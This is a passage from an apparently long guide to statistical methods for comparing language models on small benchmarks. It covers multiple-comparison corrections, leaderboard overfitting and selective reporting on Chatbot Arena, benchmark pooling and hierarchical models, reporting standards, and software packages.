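3. Retrain with the best setting on all 160 and test once on the 40.
4. Repeat until each outer fold has been the test set, and average the five scores.

This takes 5 × (10 × 5 + 1) = 255 training runs, compared with 50 for choosing a setting by ordinary cross-validation. The five rounds may choose different settings, so the result measures the whole procedure, including the choice of setting, rather than one particular model. The result's standard error has the same problems as in any cross-validation.

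### Holm's correction

When a team makes several comparisons, Holm's method limits the chance of even one false positive to 5%. The team sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

Suppose five comparisons have p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.2. Holm's thresholds are 0.01, 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so the first three are significant. The simpler Bonferroni correction would use 0.01 for all five, and only the first would be significant. Holm's method is never less sensitive than Bonferroni's and remains valid when the comparisons share items.

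Correcting for multiple comparisons makes significance much harder to reach on small tests. With ten comparisons, the smallest p-value has to be at most 0.005. On the exact McNemar test, this requires a lead of at least nine items, even if the other model wins none, compared with six for a single comparison. The correction also has to include every comparison the team made, and it does not reduce the inflated lead.

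Even a large test set may not show significant differences between the top entries after correcting for multiple comparisons. Blum and Hardt compared the top entry in a photo-rating competition with the nine below it, using 8,400 private test items. After a Bonferroni correction, it differed significantly only from the entries ranked eighth and ninth.

### Giving out less information

Other remedies let developers reuse a test set but limit what they learn from it. Dwork and colleagues propose a reusable holdout called Thresholdout, which compares a model's score on the training data with its score on the held-out data. If the two are close, the developer learns only that they agree. Otherwise, the developer receives the held-out score with random noise added.

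The number of questions Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the number of held-out items, but the number of times it can detect overfitting grows only with the square of that number. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) treats this cap on detections as the method's main limit. On 50 items, noise that hid the effect of a single answer would also hide a two-item lead. Thresholdout also needs a training score for comparison, which most benchmarks for large language models don't have.

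Blum and Hardt's Ladder is designed for leaderboards and needs no training score. In the version that sets its own threshold, the organiser does the following for each new submission:

1. Calculate how far it is ahead of the previous best.
2. Calculate the standard error of that lead from the item-by-item differences.
3. Publish the new score if the lead is larger than one standard error. Otherwise, repeat the old score.

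For items scored right or wrong, the rule requires the square of the lead to be larger than the number of discordant items. If B were the previous best, A's lead of two items would not count, because 2² is less than 8, and the leaderboard would still show 78%.

This standard is looser than statistical significance. Blum and Hardt put the threshold at a significance level of roughly 0.15. They call their use of the test a heuristic because later submissions may depend on earlier scores. On 50 items with 16% discordant, about one in seven equally good models would pass, and a model that was truly four points better would pass only a little over a third of the time.

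The Ladder worked well at the size tested. With 4,000 items on the public leaderboard, the random-answer attack produced a large bias under the usual scoring at Kaggle, which runs machine-learning competitions, and a small one under the Ladder. The two methods ranked 1,785 real submissions to the photo competition in nearly the same order.

Their worst-case guarantee is too loose to be useful on 50 items. The error bound for k submissions and n items is proportional to (log k / n)^(1/3), which for a hundred submissions is 45 percentage points, ignoring constant factors. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of items required per account is proportional to 1/ε³, where ε is the error allowed. An error of five points would require 8,000 items, again ignoring constant factors. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness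 that leads to severe overfitting when the sample is small.

Kaggle's own solution is to split the test set in two. Entrants see their scores on the public part during the competition, and the final ranking uses their scores on the private part. This gives a nearly fresh measurement at the end, but on fewer items. If 50 items were split evenly, each private item would change accuracy by four percentage points.

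### Selective reporting on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard that scores models using users' votes on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million of these comparisons and found that some developers tested many versions privately and published only one. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested ten between January and March 2025. They found no private tests by academic labs in that period.

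Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model to the leaderboard to measure how much such testing could help. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Several members of the team work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and made the models in this experiment.

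LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the intervals for the two identical copies overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. It also said that any developer may test several versions, and that the simulated gains of 100 points depend on a spread that Singh and colleagues chose arbitrarily. It estimated that 50 private tests and 3,000 votes produce a gain of about 11 points, and said this gain disappears as new votes come in.

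LMArena is right about the noise, but a developer who publishes the best of several scores exploits that noise. The intervals for the identical copies were about ±21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11. With that much noise, the best score among 27 equally good versions would be about 21 points too high on average. LMArena's figure of 11 points is consistent with the same calculation if more votes had cut the standard error to about 5.

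The simulation deserves less weight because Singh and colleagues give the gain as about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another.

The claim that the bias fades is also correct if users keep voting on the published model, because new votes work like new test items and the early luck hardly matters after enough of them. LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived. On a fixed 50-question benchmark, the bias doesn't fade, because the same questions give the lucky model the same advantage every time.

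Simon Willison, a software developer, objected that the Chatbot Arena operators' first replies avoided the issue of cherry-picking. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (Willison, 2025), he asked for a note beside each top model with the number of versions its developer had tested and all their scores. Singh and colleagues also recommend publishing every score permanently and limiting private tests, for example to three versions at a time. Readers could then use the full list of scores to estimate the selection bias.

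The operators now also have a business to protect. Their paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (Constantin, 2026).

### Reused image tests that kept their rankings

Any serious harm from reusing a test set should show up in the most popular image-recognition benchmarks, such as CIFAR-10, on which more than 15,000 papers have reported results. To find out whether models had adapted to the test images, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could.

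Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on a new CIFAR-10 test and by 11 to 14 points on a new ImageNet test, but the models stayed in almost the same order. Each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. If years of tuning had fitted later models to the old images, their gains should have shrunk on the new ones.

Recht and colleagues attribute most of the drop to slightly harder images. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original ImageNet test when they matched the original images' recognition rates among human labellers, but 2.1 points higher when they chose the images that the most labellers had recognised. They admit that an equal amount of overfitting in every model would have produced the same pattern.

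Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) looked for the same problem in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions by comparing the public and final rankings, and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) shows competitions in which the public and final scores diverged, but it picked those with the largest differences.

Hardt calls benchmarks the mistake that made machine learning. Statisticians advised keeping test sets locked away, but developers put them on the internet. In his new book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, which Quanta Magazine covered in October 2026, he argues that this worked because model rankings stayed stable, as described earlier. Image models trained from scratch on ImageNot, a collection of noisy web images designed to differ from ImageNet as much as possible, ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

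The way developers use the scores may be part of the explanation. Blum and Hardt suggest that a developer who only checks whether a new model is well above the previous best is unknowingly following the Ladder. Another part is that competing models are similar. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found that image models make highly similar predictions, which allows a test set to be reused more before models overfit to it. When two models agree on nearly every item, their scores can differ by chance only on the few remaining items.

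### Would the rankings survive on 50 items?

The size of the test set matters more than either explanation. If two models disagree on 16% of items, each model's independent error is 4.0 points on 50 items and 0.28 points on 10,000. The best of a thousand equally good models would score about 13 points too high on the small test and 0.9 on the large one. The ImageNet models that Recht and colleagues tested ranged in accuracy from 21% to 83%, so a one-point bias could hardly change their order.

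Whether a ranking carries over depends on how this error compares with the real differences between the models. The expected correlation between scores on two separate test sets is

true variance / (true variance + error variance)

| Standard deviation of true accuracies | Correlation, two sets of 50 items | Correlation, two sets of 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.86 | 0.999 |
| 2 points | 0.20 | 0.98 |

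Fifty items can therefore rank models from different generations fairly well, but a ranking of close competitors will mostly change on the next 50. Even if the competitors were similar enough to disagree on just 4% of items, the error would fall only to 2 points and the correlation in the second row would rise only from 0.20 to 0.50.

Top models with close scores changed rank even on the large image tests. The top model on the original ImageNet test led the fourth by 0.4 points, or about 200 images. On the new test, both scored 72.2%, with the original fourth-place model ranked first and the original leader third.

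*MS MARCO* (2021) gives an example from the MS MARCO search engine benchmark, whose public leaderboard uses 5,793 queries. Every participant also ran their system on 45 private queries, which the organisers resampled 1,000 times. The top system on the public leaderboard came third or fourth on average on the private queries, depending on the measure, and its rank varied much more than on the public ones. The lower rank could reflect overfitting to the public queries or just the small number of private ones, and 45 queries are too few to tell which.

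## Getting and reporting more evidence from few items

A team that can't get more questions can still learn more from the ones it has by scoring each answer more finely or by combining its results with those from other small tests.

### Scoring the probability of the right answer

Suppose the right answer to a multiple-choice question is C, and model A gives C a probability of 0.95 while model B gives it 0.55. If each model answers once, both may well be marked right. Using the probability of C as the score would preserve the difference between them.

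This removes run-to-run variation, as unlimited repeats would. In Miller's example, where the chances of a correct answer are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across items, the variance per item falls from 1/4 to 1/12, which makes a 50-item test as precise as a 150-item test would have been.

The gain is larger when comparing two models. If their probabilities have a correlation of 0.5, the covariance is 1/24, and the variance of the difference on one item is

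one sampled answer each: 1/4 + 1/4 − 2/24 = 5/12

probabilities: 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24 = 1/12

Fifty items scored by probability then give as much evidence as 250 scored by a single answer. The benefit is much smaller for models whose answer probabilities are nearly always close to 0 or 1.

The method can't be used in most tests of the strongest models, because it requires access to the model's probabilities, which some companies don't release, and a model that gives its answer immediately. If the model reasons in writing first, the probability of its final answer depends on the reasoning it happened to write, so the team has to average repeated runs instead.

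Averaging the probabilities a model gives to the right options measures something slightly different from accuracy. A model that gives the right option a probability of 0.6 on every two-option question scores 60% by this method, but its accuracy is 100% if the more probable option is taken as its answer. The team should decide which score matches the intended use before seeing either.

Another language model often marks tests with open-ended answers. Adding items can't remove the error this introduces, because a judge biased toward one model's style will have that bias on every item. Anand (2026) analysed 350,000 such marks in *Ask Which, Not How Good*. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions, two judges marking 30 items were as reliable as one judge marking 77. Adding a second judge usually costs less than writing 47 new questions.

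### Pooling several small benchmarks

Suppose A and B also take two other small tests, with no questions in common. The usual way to combine the three gains is to weight each by its precision:

weight = 1 / SE²

pooled gain = Σ (weight × gain) / Σ weight

pooled standard error = 1 / √(Σ weight)

| Benchmark | Items | A alone – B alone | Gain (points) | Standard error (points) | 95% interval | Exact p-value |
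|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | 5–3 | 4.0 | 5.7 | −7.1 to 15.1 | 0.73 |
| Second | 80 | 9–3 | 7.5 | 4.3 | −0.9 to 15.9 | 0.15 |
| Third | 100 | 11–4 | 7.0 | 3.8 | −0.5 to 14.5 | 0.12 |
| Pooled | 230 | 25–10 | 6.6 | 2.5 | 1.6 to 11.6 | 0.017 |

The pooled gain is significant even though none of the individual gains is. The third benchmark has the smallest standard error and gets 44% of the weight, while the first gets 20%.

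The p-value in the last row comes from adding up the discordant items and running the exact test on the totals. This is safer than the weighted average when discordant items are few. If two models agreed on every item of one benchmark, that benchmark would have a standard error of zero and an infinite weight.

The team has to choose the benchmarks before seeing the results. If it had left out a fourth test with a 2–9 split, adding that test would raise the pooled p-value to about 0.30.

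### When pooling hides a conflict

The same totals can come from very different results.

| Benchmark | Items | A alone – B alone | Gain (points) | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | 1–8 | −14.0 | 0.039 |
| Second | 80 | 12–1 | +13.8 | 0.003 |
| Third | 100 | 12–1 | +11.0 | 0.003 |
| Pooled | 230 | 25–10 | +7.4 | 0.017 |

A is ahead overall, but anyone whose work resembles the first benchmark should probably choose B.

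A standard check for such conflicts is

Q = Σ weight × (gain − pooled gain)²

If the true gain is the same on all three benchmarks, Q averages about 2, one less than the number of benchmarks. Q is 0.3 in the first case (p = 0.88) and 17.3 in the second (p = 0.0002). On small benchmarks Q can easily miss a real difference between the gains, so a low value is weak evidence that they agree. *Measured or Real?* (2026) also warns against pooling only when such a test detects no difference, because that means choosing the analysis after seeing the data. It is simpler to publish every benchmark's gain next to the pooled one.

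In a real example from the same paper, Qwen2-1.5B trailed Llama-3.2-3B by 3.8 points when the prompt contained no worked examples and led by 16.6 points when it contained two, for an average lead of 6.4 points. The order reversed in this way for 16 pairs of models, and the pooled analysis identified a better model in 15 of them.

Hu, Liu and Fu (2026), in *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say*, suggest comparing the average lead with its spread, the standard deviation of the lead across parts of the benchmark. In their study of methods for finding the cause of software failures, 14 of the 15 average leads larger than their spread held on every part of the benchmark, while six of the eight smaller than their spread reversed on at least one part.

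Some of that pattern follows from arithmetic, because their benchmarks have only three or four parts. With three parts, if the average lead is larger than its spread, the lead on any one part can be only slightly negative. The rule is still a convenient summary. In the first case above, the average lead is 6.2 points and the spread is 1.9. In the second, the average lead is 3.6 points and the spread is 15.3.

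### Letting the gain differ by benchmark

A hierarchical model assumes that each benchmark has its own true gain, and that these gains vary around an overall average with standard deviation τ. Each benchmark's weight becomes 1/(SE² + τ²), so a large benchmark can't dominate the average when the true gains differ.

*Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026) combines results from three datasets in this way. Because three results are too few to estimate τ well, it uses a multiplier of 4.30, from Student's t-distribution with two degrees of freedom, instead of 1.96. In the first case above, where the estimate of τ is zero, this method gives the same gain of 6.6 points but an interval of −4 to +18. In the second case, where τ is about 14 points, the overall gain is 4 points and the interval is about −33 to +41.

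The pooled gain in the first case is therefore significant by one method but not by the other, because the two methods estimate different quantities. The narrow interval is for A's average gain on these three kinds of question, while the wide one is for its gain on other benchmarks of the same sort, which the team has to estimate from a sample of three benchmarks.

The model also gives a better estimate for each benchmark by pulling it towards the average. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) derives the formula for groups of people, but it works equally well for benchmarks:

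estimate = overall gain + τ² / (τ² + SE²) × (gain − overall gain)

In the first case, all three estimates become 6.6. In the second, the first benchmark's estimate changes from −14 to about −11.5, so the conflict is still visible.

More elaborate versions can handle repeated runs, related questions and several benchmarks at once. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* reports that ignoring this structure can produce spurious differences between models. NIST found that a well-specified statistical model of this type estimates uncertainty more efficiently than simpler methods, but relies on more assumptions about the data. With only two or three benchmarks, the assumptions about τ largely determine the width of the interval.

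### Items that count twice

These calculations all assume that the benchmarks share no items. Suppose A alone is right on five items of a test and B alone is right on none, which gives a p-value of 0.063. If the team then adds a French translation of the test and gets the same results, the pooled split is 10–0 and the p-value falls to 0.002, although the team has learned almost nothing new.

Benchmarks often overlap. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and found that 42.6% of the benchmarks reused data from existing ones. Before pooling benchmarks, a team should remove duplicates and average the scores for translations of the same question into one score.

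### Pooling four models on 150 idioms

The same problem arises when a team pools models that answered the same items. Attia and colleagues tested four models before and after several kinds of further training, on 150 idioms, 198 proverbs and 180 questions about culture. Each model took each test three times, with the answer options in a different order. Each kind of training therefore had 12 before-and-after comparisons per idiom, or 1,800 in total, but only 150 idioms, so they resampled whole items, keeping all 12 comparisons for an item together.

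Seven of their eight pooled intervals included zero. The exception was training on poetry, which improved accuracy on idioms. The table shows that result and one for proverbs, in percentage points.

| Model | Idioms, after poetry training | Proverbs, after cultural training |
|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | −1.1 | −3.7 |
| Fanar-1-9B | +1.6 | −3.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | +2.0 | +1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +6.9 | +3.2 |
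| Pooled (95% interval) | +2.3 (0.4 to 4.3) | −0.5 (−2.1 to 1.2) |

In the right-hand column, the pooled change is almost zero because the two models built for Arabic got worse and the two multilingual ones got better.

The gain on idioms is less certain than its interval suggests. Llama accounts for 31 of the 42 net improvements. The interval accounts for variation in the choice of idioms but not in the choice of models. Treating the four models as a sample of possible models widens it to about −3 to +8. The p-value of 0.021 would also not be significant after correcting for eight comparisons.

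Of the 72 tests on single runs, five were significant. Attia and colleagues consider this close to what chance would produce, since 5% of 72 is 3.6. But the exact test has a false positive rate below 5% when few answers change, so chance alone would probably produce about two significant results. Some of the training effects may be real, but the data aren't enough to identify them.

Attia and colleagues argue that the content of the poems caused the gain on idioms, because a control group of models trained on general Arabic exam questions lost 2.4 points. But the control scores don't fit a test of 150 idioms. ALLaM scored 80.31% in one control run, which would be about 120.5 right answers out of 150 but matches 261 out of 325. The other 11 control scores also fit 325 items. The control models were probably tested on a different version of the test, which would make the comparison much weaker.

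### What to report

Readers can see that discrepancy only because the paper gives both the item count and the score of every run. The following could serve as a minimum report for the running example, assuming that each model answered once and the team had fixed everything beforehand.

| What to report | Running example |
|---|---|
| Number of items | 50 |
| Right answers | A 41, B 39 |
| Discordant items | A alone 5, B alone 3 |
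| Gain, with paired 95% interval | +4 points, −7 to +15 |
| Runs per model | 1 |
| How and when the team fixed the split | Random draw, before any training |
| Versions tried | 1 of each model |

Readers can recalculate the p-value and the interval from the first three rows. They depend on the team to state the last three, which can't be recovered from the scores. For larger comparisons, Miller also recommends giving the correlation between the two models' scores.

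A typical overclaim would be: "Model A outperforms model B, raising accuracy from 78% to 82%."

An accurate report would read: "On 50 questions, model A got 41 right and model B got 39, a difference of 4 percentage points (95% interval −7 to +15, exact McNemar p = 0.73). Only A was right on 5 questions, and only B on 3. Each model answered each question once. We chose the test set before seeing any results and tried only one version of each model. We can't tell from this result which model is better."

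Writing that the two models "perform equally well" would be another overclaim.

Arawjo's *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* says that AI companies usually draw error bars on charts one standard error long in each direction, often without a label. Such a bar has only about a 68% chance of covering the true value. On the third benchmark above, it would run from 3 to 11 points, which looks like a clear gain, but the 95% interval includes zero.

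### How many papers do this

Only 16.0% of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Anand found a higher share, 45.8%, among 227 papers from 2024 to 2026 that compared systems using a language model as the judge. In the same sample, 70.0% gave the number of items and 19.8% said whether they had repeated the evaluation. (One caption gives the sample as 92 papers, but the percentages fit 227.)

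The two figures don't show that practice is improving, because Anand looked at a different kind of paper and counted any standard deviation as a report of uncertainty. The count also ranged from 46% to 67% depending on who did the coding.

Item-by-item results are even rarer. Hu and colleagues looked for them in 23 papers on software failures and could access the published material for 21. None provided enough data to recalculate all of its main paired comparisons.

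### Software

Several free Python packages do these calculations:

- Chandrahas's evalci takes a table with one row per model and item and returns a one-line summary with the gain, its interval, the p-value and the number of items. It can also correct for multiple comparisons. Its interval for a gain is a bootstrap interval, so with few discordant items the exact p-value is more reliable.
- Arawjo's evalstats is designed for small samples. Its published tests don't yet cover its intervals for repeated runs, and it makes no recommendation for models that answered different items.
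- Bowyer and colleagues' bayes_evals calculates the Bayesian intervals they recommend, including the paired one.
- HiBayES fits hierarchical models. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, developed it at the UK AI Security Institute, and the package reads results from the evaluation program Inspect.

None of them can tell how many splits or prompts a team tried before it saved the results.

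### Choosing a model when the lead is not significant

A firm that has to pick A or B today can't wait for a statistically significant result. If the two models cost the same and switching is free, it should choose A, because the evidence favors A.

How strongly the result favors A depends on what the firm assumed beforehand. The earlier calculation from the 5–3 split gave a 75% probability that A is better. Bowyer and colleagues' simpler method, which doesn't use the pairing, repeatedly draws a plausible accuracy for each model and counts how often A's is higher. It gives about 69%.

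Both figures allow for very large differences between the models. If close competitors typically differ by only about two points, the formula for pulling estimates towards an average applies here too, with an overall gain of zero and τ of two points:

4 × 2² / (2² + 5.7²) = 0.4 points

The expected gain is then 0.4 points, not four, and the probability that A is better is about 59%. For a firm with 100,000 queries a month, that is about 440 more correct answers a month. The firm should pay more for A only if those answers are worth the extra cost. If switching from B to A takes weeks of work, the firm should probably stay with B.

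A scientific claim needs stronger evidence because other researchers may spend months building on a method that doesn't work, whereas the firm can switch back next month. A new model can also easily lead by chance. If two models are equally good and disagree on 16% of questions, the new one will be ahead on about 43% of 50-item tests. If researchers accepted every such lead, the field would accumulate many improvements that don't exist.

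Researchers, unlike the firm, can also leave the question open. They can publish the counts so that others can pool them, or wait until they have the 785 items needed to detect a four-point gain.
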